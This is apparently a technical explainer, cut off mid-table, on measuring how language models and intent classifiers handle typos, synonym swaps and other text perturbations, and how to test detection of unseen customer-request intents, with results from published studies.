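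These scores require a single correct answer. For open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues used a reward model, a model trained on human preferences that rates the quality of an answer. The average rating of Llama2-chat-70B fell by 4.7%, 12.1% and 21.5% at their three levels of misspelling, and by less than 3% when they swapped words or inserted synonyms. But the reward model read the misspelled question together with the answer, so the misspellings may have lowered some of the ratings even when the answers were no worse.

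### When the answer should change

A classifier that labelled every message "lost card" would have a flip rate of zero. To catch this kind of false robustness, a suite also needs alterations that should change the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the distinction between alterations that should change the answer and those that should not central to CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models by their behaviour.

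In a CheckList invariance test, the model's answer must stay the same when the input is changed. For instance, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't affect whether the model considers the tweet positive. In a directional expectation test, the answer must change in a known way. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet must not make its predicted sentiment more positive, and a model that classifies bank customers' messages should assign a different intent when "I lost my card" is changed to "I found my card." Neither type requires labelled data, because both compare two answers from the same model. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, small sets of simple new sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."

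Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on the late-2019 versions of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's commercial sentiment services, and on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Swapping two adjacent characters changed the prediction for between 3.8% (RoBERTa) and 10.4% (Amazon) of tweets. When the task was to decide whether two questions are duplicates, the same change altered 18.2% of BERT's answers and 12.0% of RoBERTa's, although both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary test data.

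The systems ranked differently on the directional tests. Adding a negative phrase made Google's sentiment score clearly more positive in 34.6% of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8%. Typos flipped RoBERTa's predictions least often, but it failed this test 13.2% of the time, while BERT never failed it. A model that is stable under typos may still respond wrongly to changes that matter.

### Random noise and deliberate search

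The suites described so far alter text without regard to the model's answers, so they estimate how much damage ordinary mistakes do. An adversarial test searches for the alteration that harms a particular model most, which measures how badly the model can do when someone is trying to cause an error. A bank would want the first kind of test for its customer messages and an adversarial test for its fraud filter.

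Adversarial and random perturbations can give very different results at the same strength. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced units of text at the same positions, once with replacements chosen to harm the model's predictions and once with random ones. The chosen replacements did more damage in all six small models tested. The difference must come from the choice of replacement, since the number and position of the changes were identical.

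*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used both approaches on systems that make decisions from short texts. Random noise reduced the accuracy of one system, Jev, by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. A search against another system, Laya, found that a few typos could flip high-confidence decisions. Because the systems differ, these results don't show how much more damage a search does than random noise. But a system whose average accuracy drops only slightly under random typos may still have weak spots that a search would find.

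### Moradi and Samwald's results

Moradi and Samwald ran their 14 rules on five tasks: classifying questions by the type of answer they require, judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in news stories, rating how similar two sentences are, and choosing the sentence that answers a question. They tested large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which were leading pretrained models at the time, and ELMo, an older model built on LSTMs. They trained all four on clean text and altered only the test data.

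The table gives the scores on question classification with at most one alteration per question. The measure is micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each question gets exactly one label.

| Test data | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.8 |
| Character insertion | 77.4 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Character deletion | 76.2 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
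| Replacement | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| Swap | 76.5 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| Character repetition | 78.8 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Common misspelling | 58.4 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Letter case | 78.3 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Word deletion | 75.1 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| Word repetition | 89.3 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 82.8 |
| Synonym | 65.7 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Negation | 89.1 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 83.5 |
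| Verb number | 88.2 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| Verb tense | 89.0 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 81.2 |
| Word order | 74.5 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 62.9 |

Inserting one random character lowered BERT's score by 13 points, and common misspellings lowered it by 32. The larger drop is surprising because the models had probably seen many common misspellings in pretraining. One possible reason, which Moradi and Samwald don't test, is that lists of common misspellings contain mostly longer words that carry the meaning of a question, such as "length", whereas a random typo may fall in a word like "the".

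Repeated words and errors in verb number or tense had little effect. Negation also had little effect, presumably because a question about which planet is *not* red still asks for a planet. On film reviews, where a "not" matters more, negation lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.2% to 84.6%. XLNet was the most robust to shuffled words, and Moradi and Samwald suggest this is because it was pretrained to predict words in many different orders.

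The results for word deletion, synonyms and negation are less exact than the others. These rules can change a text's meaning, so annotators checked the texts and corrected labels where necessary, stopping at 200 texts per dataset. With 200 texts and a score near 75, the standard error is about 3 points. The clean score comes from the full test set, so part of the apparent drop could also come from which texts the annotators kept.

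The drops on the other tasks were similar when averaged over the rules. The table lists them in points, first for the character rules and then for the word rules.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification | 15.8 / 8.8 | 17.1 / 9.4 | 16.6 / 8.0 | 8.8 / 7.3 |
| Sentiment | 17.4 / 11.0 | 18.4 / 11.5 | 17.0 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 11.2 |
| Finding names | 12.2 / 10.8 | 12.4 / 11.0 | 12.2 / 10.2 | 10.2 / 11.3 |
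| Sentence similarity | 9.8 / 10.0 | 10.4 / 10.4 | 10.5 / 9.9 | 9.2 / 10.2 |
| Question answering | 12.2 / 8.8 | 13.4 / 10.1 | 12.4 / 7.9 | 7.8 / 7.5 |

Raising the limit from one to four alterations per text made surprisingly little difference. On question classification, BERT's average drop under the character rules rose only from 15.8 to 18.3 points. Some questions may have been too short for four alterations, but it also seems that BERT misclassified some questions after a single typo and still classified others correctly after several.

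### Why typos are costly

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet process text as word pieces, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments. A frequent word such as "payment" normally has its own entry, and the model has learned a rich representation of its meaning in pretraining. "Paymnet" has no entry, so the tokeniser, the program that divides text into pieces, splits it into fragments, perhaps "pay", "m" and "net". Swapping two letters has replaced a familiar piece with several that the model learned mainly from other words, so a change that looks small to a person alters the model's input almost completely at that point.

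ELMo instead builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. "Paymnet" and "payment" have the same letters in nearly the same order, so their representations can stay close. This probably explains why inserting a character lowered ELMo's score on question classification by 4.4 points, while the other three models lost 13 to 14. Of the four models, ELMo scored lowest on clean questions but highest on those with an inserted character.

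ELMo's advantage was not general, though. It still lost 23 points when common misspellings were introduced, and on sentence similarity its average loss under the character rules was almost the same as BERT's. The models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tokenisation.

Current language models still mostly process text as word pieces, but they are trained on far more of it than earlier models were, including many typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this exposure is why the models handle realistic typos better than naive typos. If a misspelling is frequent enough, a model can learn what its fragments mean together.

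### Results for current language models

Noisy text can lower a current model's score by less than one point or more than ten, depending largely on the task. The drop is small on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. Yu and colleagues gave French questions from seven tasks to six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. At the higher noise strength (5% of words altered for apostrophes, 10% for accents and typos), accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points overall. Keyboard typos did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

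Yu and colleagues also sorted the originally correct answers by margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. Flips to a wrong answer were concentrated in the quarter with the smallest margins. This fits the fragile questions in the 2021 results, and it means a bank can partly predict from the clean text alone which messages are at risk.

Confidence was less reliable on altered text, at least in some cases. At about 46% confidence, Qwen3-14B answered 51% of the original questions correctly but only 34% of the strongly altered ones. Running the text through a spelling and grammar checker beforehand recovered some of the lost accuracy, between 0.2 and 0.9 points at the higher strength.

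Typos lower scores more on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models and found that typos in 10% of words hardly affected natural language inference for the Qwen models, but scores on mathematical word problems fell clearly as typos increased. One misread detail can spoil every later step of a calculation. Averaged over tasks, the relative drop for Qwen was also larger in Bengali (17.5%) than in English (5.6%). Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and noisy text.

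Much larger commercial models have the same problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and altered spacing lower models' accuracy by several points, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both since replaced by newer models, lost about as much as open-weight models. GPT-5 had the largest absolute drops, but it was running with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse than it would with more reasoning.

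However, more reasoning may not help. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with and without its thinking mode, at a noise rate of 0.1. Both modes were about equally accurate on clean text, but with keyboard noise the thinking mode lost 14.7 points, the most of any frontier system in the comparison. The paper's proposed explanation is that reasoning amplifies damage that begins in the tokeniser. The test used only 100 questions, so the ranking of the systems is uncertain and the finding needs to be replicated with more.

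Replacing words with synonyms has given the least consistent results. In 2023, Zheng and Saparov found that it lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on mathematical word problems by 9.7 to 12.2 points, compared with 3.4 to 4.4 for typos. The same year, Wang and colleagues measured almost no effect on open questions. Zheng and Saparov chose synonyms without regard to context, which produced sentences such as "She eats three repasts per day", so poor synonyms may account for part of the loss.

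The evidence on model size is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' test, the larger models in each family lost less accuracy under strong alterations. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for Gemma, with a relative drop of 9.9% in the smallest model and 3.7% in the largest. They did not find it for Qwen, whose smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between size and robustness. On one reasoning dataset, Phi-4 had the largest drop (9.8%), while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly, though its accuracy may already have been too low to fall much.

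### Does robustness rise with task performance?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness comes mostly from mastering the task. They gave nine open-weight models 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. For each example, they used two paraphrases of the instructions, two or four worked examples, and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They also used three versions of the text: unchanged, with its spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and with random strings added at both ends. These choices make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions of each input.

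Their main score is output consistency, the share of inputs for which a model gives the same answer to all 24 versions. Consistency rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variation. On film reviews, all the models were 95 to 97% accurate and 81 to 94% consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve along with performance.

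Part of this relation is built into the score, since a model that is nearly always right can only rarely give different answers to versions of the same review. To account for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the consistency they observed with a chance baseline. A model that got each version right independently with a probability of 97% would get all 24 right only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴), well below the observed consistency. But this baseline is easy to beat, because some reviews are harder than others. Errors therefore cluster on the same reviews, and answers to the 24 versions of one review are far from independent.

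Very poor performance produces the opposite distortion. In a reanalysis of earlier results on questions about financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models (0.04) and the highest robustness score (0.63). The robustness score is higher when a model's marks vary less between versions of a question, and the marks of a model that nearly always fails hardly vary.

Ganesh and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy did not predict robustness to typos seems to contradict the claim, but they compared models on a single dataset, whereas most of the spread in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' data comes from differences between easy and hard datasets. In both studies, accuracy is a weaker predictor of robustness within one dataset. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. The alterations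 also differ, as none of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' 24 versions contains a misspelled word.

A developer choosing between models should measure both clean and altered accuracy on the actual task, because the drop alone can mislead, as it can across sources. In Ganesh and colleagues' test, typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 71.8% to 60.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 62.4% to 61.1%. Qwen2.5 looked more robust, but it was only one point more accurate on messages with typos and more than nine points less accurate on clean ones.

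Averages can also hide the effect of prompt wording. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of wording, number of examples or temperature explained at most about 0.5% of the variation in scores on any dataset. But even on film reviews, between 6% and 19% of inputs received more than one answer across the 24 versions.

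## Do the altered texts still mean the same?

A perturbation test compares the model's answer to an altered text with the correct answer to the original. This is fair only if the alteration is label-preserving, meaning the original's correct answer is still correct for the altered text. Otherwise the test can count a right answer as an error.

### How an alteration changes the correct answer

**Synonym replacement** can reverse a text's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined the output of TextFooler, a program that searches for word replacements that change a classifier's answer. In one positive film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but most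 readers would also judge the altered text negative.

One cause is that a word has different synonyms for each of its senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a possible replacement. WordNet also lists "urge", which fits only when "recommend" means to push for something. A rule that ignores context may pick either.

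**Word deletion** has three possible outcomes, as the message "I have lost my card PIN" shows. Without "have", the request is the same. Without "PIN", it becomes a report of a lost card, which belongs under another intent. Without "lost", it is no longer a request, so no intent is correct.

**Negation** matters little when the task is to classify questions, but it turns "the film is good" into a negative review.

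A change of meaning doesn't always change the label. If "Tuesday" becomes "Thursday" in a complaint about a late card, the complaint is still about a late card. Conversely, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. A validity check should therefore test whether the label is still correct, as well as whether the two texts mean the same.

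### How far can invalid items distort the score?

Suppose the bank alters 1,000 messages, and this changes the correct intent of 100 of them. A model that labels all 1,000 correctly matches only 900 of the old labels, so its measured accuracy is 90%, which is 10 percentage points too low.

Real models don't always follow the new meaning. Let *v* be the share of altered items with a new correct answer. Among those items, let *n* be the share for which the model gives the new answer and *o* the share for which it gives the old one. The test gives credit for *o* when it should give credit for *n*, so it overstates the drop by

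*v* × (*n* − *o*).

With *v* = 10%, *n* = 70% and *o* = 20%, the drop is 5 points too large. If the model instead ignores every change of meaning, *n* is 0 and *o* is 100%, so the drop is 10 points too small.

Invalid items can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. In this invented example, one model responds to changes in meaning and the other mostly ignores them.

| | Attentive assistant | Insensitive assistant |
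|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 valid messages | 810 | 765 |
| Old answers on the 100 invalid messages | 5 | 85 |
| New answers on the 100 invalid messages | 90 | 5 |
| Measured accuracy | 81.5% | 85.0% |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 77.0% |

Invalid items are likely to be more common among the successes of an adversarial search than among randomly altered texts. The search keeps trying replacements until the model's answer changes, and reversing the meaning of the text is an effective way to change the answer.

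### What human checks found

Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge altered texts shown next to the originals. Each person saw 30 texts with character-level changes, repeated words or changed verb forms. On average, they judged that 94% of these were understandable and kept their meaning. Even if the other 6% all produced false failures, they would account for well under half of the 15.8 points that BERT lost on question classification with character-level changes.

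Each person also judged 20 texts altered by deletion, synonyms, negation or shuffled word order. Only 39% still made sense with the original label, 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. Without filtering, even a perfect reader could lose up to 61 points on such a set.

For the main experiments, three annotators had already removed texts altered with deletions, synonyms or negation if no label fitted them. The table shows the share they rejected, calculated from the number of texts they had to check to collect 200 usable ones. The ranges cover the five datasets.

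| Rule | At most one alteration | At most four |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 9–23% | 43–57% |
| Synonym | 6–16% | 20–35% |
| Negation | 4–32% | 12–38% |

These rates are mostly lower than the 49% in the user study, perhaps because that study included shuffled word order. The annotators did not check shuffled texts, so part of BERT's 16-point drop on shuffled questions may come from questions whose meaning changed. Filtering can also make a test too easy. When more than half of the texts with several deletions are thrown out, the remaining ones are probably those where the missing words mattered least.

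Checking took about a minute per text, which comes to over 250 hours for the more than 15,000 texts. Few evaluators will do this for every new suite. A faster option is to check a random sample from each rule and report the share of invalid items. The sample should include texts scored as correct, because checking only the apparent errors would miss invalid items where a wrong answer was marked right.

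Morris and colleagues checked two attacks that use synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 successful examples. They rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the researchers' minimum of 4. Earlier studies had often asked only whether the two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when texts share most of their words. The ratings that Morris and colleagues collected are still a rough guide, since on average only about five of the ten raters chose the same option.

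In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human annotators to filter the examples in their benchmark, AdvGLUE. They ran a range of attacks on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and showed each machine-made example to five annotators. They kept an example only if at least four annotators gave it the original label.

"Adversarial GLUE" reports that around 90% of the examples generated by the attacks either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The paper's breakdown doesn't support such a high figure. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80% of the examples before any annotator saw them, because the examples failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. The annotators therefore rejected about 50 to 70% of the examples they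 saw, which is still high.

Typos were less of a problem than replaced words. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Before filtering, kappa on film reviews was 0.50 for TextBugger, which inserts typos, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which replaces words.

Models still did badly on the examples that passed. ELECTRA-large's average score fell from 93.2 on GLUE to 41.7 on AdvGLUE, and DeBERTa-large's fell from 92.7 to 60.9. Invalid labels can't explain most of this drop. But AdvGLUE also includes hand-written challenge sets, and its machine-made examples were included only if they fooled several models. The scores therefore show that real weaknesses exist, but not how often ordinary users would run into them.

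*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people replaced words by hand and produced a substantial number of texts that kept their original meaning but still fooled a classifier. These texts were no more natural than those generated by the best algorithms, but people needed far fewer attempts to produce them.

### Why a similarity filter can pass a reversed sentence

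Because human checks are slow, many suites use an automatic filter. It turns the original and the altered text into embeddings and keeps the pair if their cosine similarity is above a threshold.

"My card is working" and "My card is not working" differ by one word and have the same topic, so their embeddings can be very close even though they need different replies. Chiang and Lee point out that most sentence encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns from context represents them similarly.

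Chiang and Lee took news texts that TextFooler had attacked. At the positions TextFooler had changed, they replaced between one and ten words with synonyms, antonyms or random words, and then measured the similarity to the original. The scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for valid and invalid replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

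Some attacks also check how similar the new word is to the old one, using word embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well this similarity separated valid synonyms from invalid replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and they put chance at 0.5. It scored 0.98 when the invalid replacements were antonyms, but 0.63 when they were synonyms of the wrong sense. Such a filter would usually stop "good" from becoming "bad", but it could easily let "recommend" become "urge".

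Attacks that replace words with synonyms often choose a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. In successful examples from PWWS, an attack based on WordNet, 75.4% of 26,600 replacements were synonyms for the wrong sense and only 20.2% were synonyms for the right one. The share of examples whose label became wrong was probably much lower, because the task was to sort news by topic, and a football report with a badly chosen verb is still about sport.

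Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose higher thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, but TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell sharply on all five datasets.

| Dataset | Success with original settings | Success with strict settings |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
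| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Some of the lost successes were genuine, since strict thresholds also reject some valid replacements. The sentence threshold had little effect by itself. When Morris and colleagues removed the word threshold but kept the other two checks, the success rate on Yelp rose back to 74.6%.

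Some of the remaining successful attacks clearly expose real model failures. One reviewer advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing only "film" to "films" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive.

Automatic filters are still in use. For *Prototype Transformer* (2026), Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues built a suite with 500 sentence pairs in each of seven categories: synonyms, typos, spelling variants, word forms, contractions, punctuation and abbreviations. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.75 and filled gaps from prepared lists. They do not describe any human check that the meaning stayed the same.

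The average similarity was 0.828 for synonyms but only 0.775 for typos, although the typos changed about one character per sentence. If similarity is supposed to measure meaning, typos should score higher than synonyms, because a reader can usually understand a word despite a single typo. With the typo average so close to the threshold, the filter probably also rejected many harmless typos.

The suite has no correct answers, so Yordanov and colleagues measured how much a model's probabilities for the next word changed between the two versions, and treated a smaller change as more robust. This favours insensitive models. Mamba, one of the four small models they compared, showed the smallest change in most categories. But when they added or removed a negation, which should often affect what comes next, Mamba's most probable next word stayed the same in 99.2% of cases. Some of its apparent robustness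 may be a weak response to its input.

### Do artificial typos resemble real ones?

An altered text can keep its label and still be unlike anything a customer would type. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) compared artificial typos with people's real errors. They collected the real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and replaced words in the test text with them wherever a misspelling was known.

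They then trained German-to-English translation models on clean or noisy text. The table gives the results for one type of model in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
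| Scrambled letters, keyboard typos and natural errors | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on keyboard typos almost removed the damage from keyboard typos but didn't help at all with natural errors. A developer who tested only with keyboard typos would have thought the problem was solved. The improvement from training on natural errors is somewhat inflated, because some of the same misspellings appeared in both the training and the test text. The keyboard rule changed a letter in every word, while the natural errors affected only about 40% of words, so the first row doesn't show that keyboard typos are worse than natural errors.

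Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German errors and found two kinds that their artificial rules did not produce. Errors based on how words sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", made up 34%, and missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren", made up 32%.

A wider mix of artificial noise can do better. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used four kinds, including inserted characters. Training on this mix recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the translation quality lost to natural errors. The same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a test made from Reddit comments, which contain slang and informal grammar as well as spelling errors.

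These were small translation models trained mostly on clean text, so their huge losses are weak evidence about current language models, which were exposed to many misspellings in pretraining. The difference between kinds of noise still matters. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that keyboard-based typos are a fair substitute for natural errors when they affect 10% of words but not when they affect 70%, although one family of experiments is not enough to rely on.

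Collected natural errors have their own biases. Wikipedia's edit history contains only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected, and language learners make different mistakes from native speakers. Neither source is likely to contain many autocorrect errors, such as a misspelled word replaced with a real but wrong one. Natural errors can also change the correct answer, so they need the same validity checks as artificial ones.

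### What artificial noise is still good for

The main argument for artificial noise is that evaluators can control it. They can change one thing at a time, apply the same change to every model, increase it step by step, and repeat the test exactly. Natural errors come mixed together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. If a valid one-letter change turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model has a real weakness, even if that typo is rare.

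Such a test can't by itself predict the loss of accuracy in use, because that depends on how often errors occur. If 8% of the bank's messages contain a typo and accuracy on those messages is 10 points lower, typos lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points. This estimate holds only if the artificial typos are as hard for the model as the customers' own. The test may predict the ranking of models better than the size of the drop, but Belinkov and Bisk's results show that a model can be robust to one kind of error and still do badly on another.

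The bank could test the assumption on its own data. Staff would take a sample of misspelled messages from the logs, write a corrected copy of each, and label the intent by hand. Running the assistant on both versions would measure how much customers' real errors reduce its accuracy.

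## How do you test a model on classes it never saw?

To test whether a system flags requests that fit no listed intent, evaluators need examples of such requests. These are hard to collect because a bank, for example, can't list every request it failed to foresee. Researchers therefore usually train the classifier on only some of a dataset's classes and use messages from the rest, called held-out classes, as unfamiliar input.

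The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose which classes will be known, either by a fixed rule or at random.
2. Remove every example of the other classes from the training data and from the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings.
3. Train a classifier on the known classes.
4. Decide when the system should answer "unknown", for example when its confidence is below a threshold.
5. Test the system on messages from all the classes, and count "unknown" as the right answer for every message from a removed class.
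6. Repeat with other choices of known classes and average the results.

### Early tests on 20 Newsgroups

20 Newsgroups is a collection of about 20,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, and the task is to identify each post's group. For *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple classifier on 15 groups and left out five. The classifier still had an average confidence of 65% on posts from the five missing groups. Its confidence separated these posts from posts in the 15 groups with an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Two similar tests on Reuters news stories gave AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95.

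In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a small LSTM on the ten even-numbered groups of the 20, and it correctly classified 95.5% of the test posts from those groups. They then tested it on posts from the ten odd-numbered groups and on text from a separate corpus, the One Billion Word Benchmark. The groups are usually numbered alphabetically, which puts related groups such as baseball and hockey next to each other and therefore in opposite halves. As a result, some of the held-out posts are close to the training data.

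Their main measure was entropy, which is higher when a classifier spreads its probability over more classes:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ).

Probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 have an entropy of about 0.52, while three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three classes. Unlike confidence, which depends only on the top probability, entropy depends on all of them. A detector can use entropy directly as an anomaly score.

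Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of getting the probabilities. With most of them, entropy was highest on the separate corpus, lower on the held-out groups and lowest on the known groups. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the held-out groups. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten networks with the same design but different random starting values. Ensembles probably did better because their networks agree on familiar posts but often disagree on unfamiliar ones. If one network gives "hockey" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "motorcycles" 0.9, their average for either group is at most about 0.5.

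They also mixed familiar and unfamiliar posts, discarded predictions below a confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Every prediction on an unfamiliar post is wrong, so if half the posts are unfamiliar, accuracy without a threshold can't exceed 50%. A higher threshold raises accuracy if it removes mostly unfamiliar posts. Ensembles did best on this test too. Two methods that take less compute, and add randomness only to the network's last layer, did worse than a single ordinary network, especially on the separate corpus.

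These results come from one split and a very small network trained only on the newsgroup posts, so they are weak evidence about pretrained models. Ensembles also need more computation, since all ten networks have to process every message. In the paper's image experiments, five networks gave most of the benefit.

This study's terms can confuse readers of later work. Ovadia and colleagues call the odd-numbered groups "shifted" and describe only the separate corpus as completely OOD. Elsewhere in the paper, "shifted" describes inputs that still belong to one of the training classes, which posts from the odd-numbered groups do not. Later researchers would call both sets OOD. They would probably call the odd-numbered groups near-OOD, because those posts closely resemble the training data, and the separate corpus far-OOD.

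### The standard test for customer requests

For customer requests, researchers usually test with 25%, 50% and 75% of the classes known. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) did this on BANKING77, CLINC150 and a set of programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, and averaged ten runs at each percentage. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same percentages with five random draws.

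Averaging matters because some draws are much easier than others. If the draw removes an intent about lost cards but keeps one about stolen cards, the removed messages will be hard to detect. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) used ten draws at each percentage. On BANKING77, the AUROC of plain confidence had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 between draws. An average of ten draws therefore has a standard error of about 0.01, so small differences between studies with different draws mean little. Comparing two methods on the same draws removes much of this noise.

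### A decision rule based on distance

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed shows how a system can reject a message without having seen any unknown examples. They first train BERT to classify the known intents, so that it turns each message into an embedding *z*. For each known class *k*, they average the embeddings of its training messages to get a centre *c*ₖ. Each class also gets a radius *Δ*ₖ, and the rule is:

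- If the distance from *z* to *c*ₖ is greater than *Δ*ₖ for every class, answer "unknown".
- Otherwise, answer with the class whose centre is nearest.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions. "Card lost" has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 2, and "failed top-up" has its centre at (6, 0) and a radius of 3. A message at (1, 1) is 1.4 from the first centre and 5.1 from the second, so the answer is "card lost". A message at (2.5, 2) is 3.2 from the first centre and 4.0 from the second. Each distance exceeds the radius for that class, so the answer is "unknown".

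The radius must be large enough to include most messages of the class but small enough to exclude other requests. Training adjusts it using only known messages. Those outside the boundary increase the radius, and those inside reduce it.

Later methods change the shape of the boundary. A single ball fits badly if the messages of a class form several clusters, so *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) gives each class several smaller balls. With 39 known intents from BANKING77, 104 balls worked best. Zou and colleagues use ellipsoids, which can be longer in some directions than in others.

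### Accuracy and F1

**Accuracy** covers all test messages here, and "unknown" is the right answer for those from removed classes.

**F1** combines two measures for a single class. Precision is the share of messages given a label that really belong to it, and recall is the share of messages belonging to the class that get its label. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

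If a system flags 100 messages as unknown and 80 of them really are, its precision is 80%. If the test contains 160 unknown messages, its recall is 50%, and its F1 on the unknown class is 61.5%.

**Macro F1 over the known classes** is the unweighted average of their F1 scores. Many papers also report macro F1 over all classes, which treats "unknown" as one more class. With 19 known intents, "unknown" makes up only one-twentieth of that average, even if three-quarters of the test messages are unknown. In this setting, Zhang and colleagues scored 70.9% on the known classes and 84.6% on the unknown class, but their macro F1 over all classes was only 71.6%.

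### Why scores at different percentages are not comparable

The test data always contain messages from all the classes (40 per intent in BANKING77), so treating more classes as known leaves fewer unknown messages. The table shows how this affects F1 on the unknown class for two hypothetical systems and one real one. The "fixed" system always detects 80% of unknown messages and wrongly flags 10% of known ones. The "flag everything" system labels every message "unknown".

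| Known intents | Known messages | Unknown messages | Fixed system | Flag everything | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (25%) | 760 | 2,320 | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
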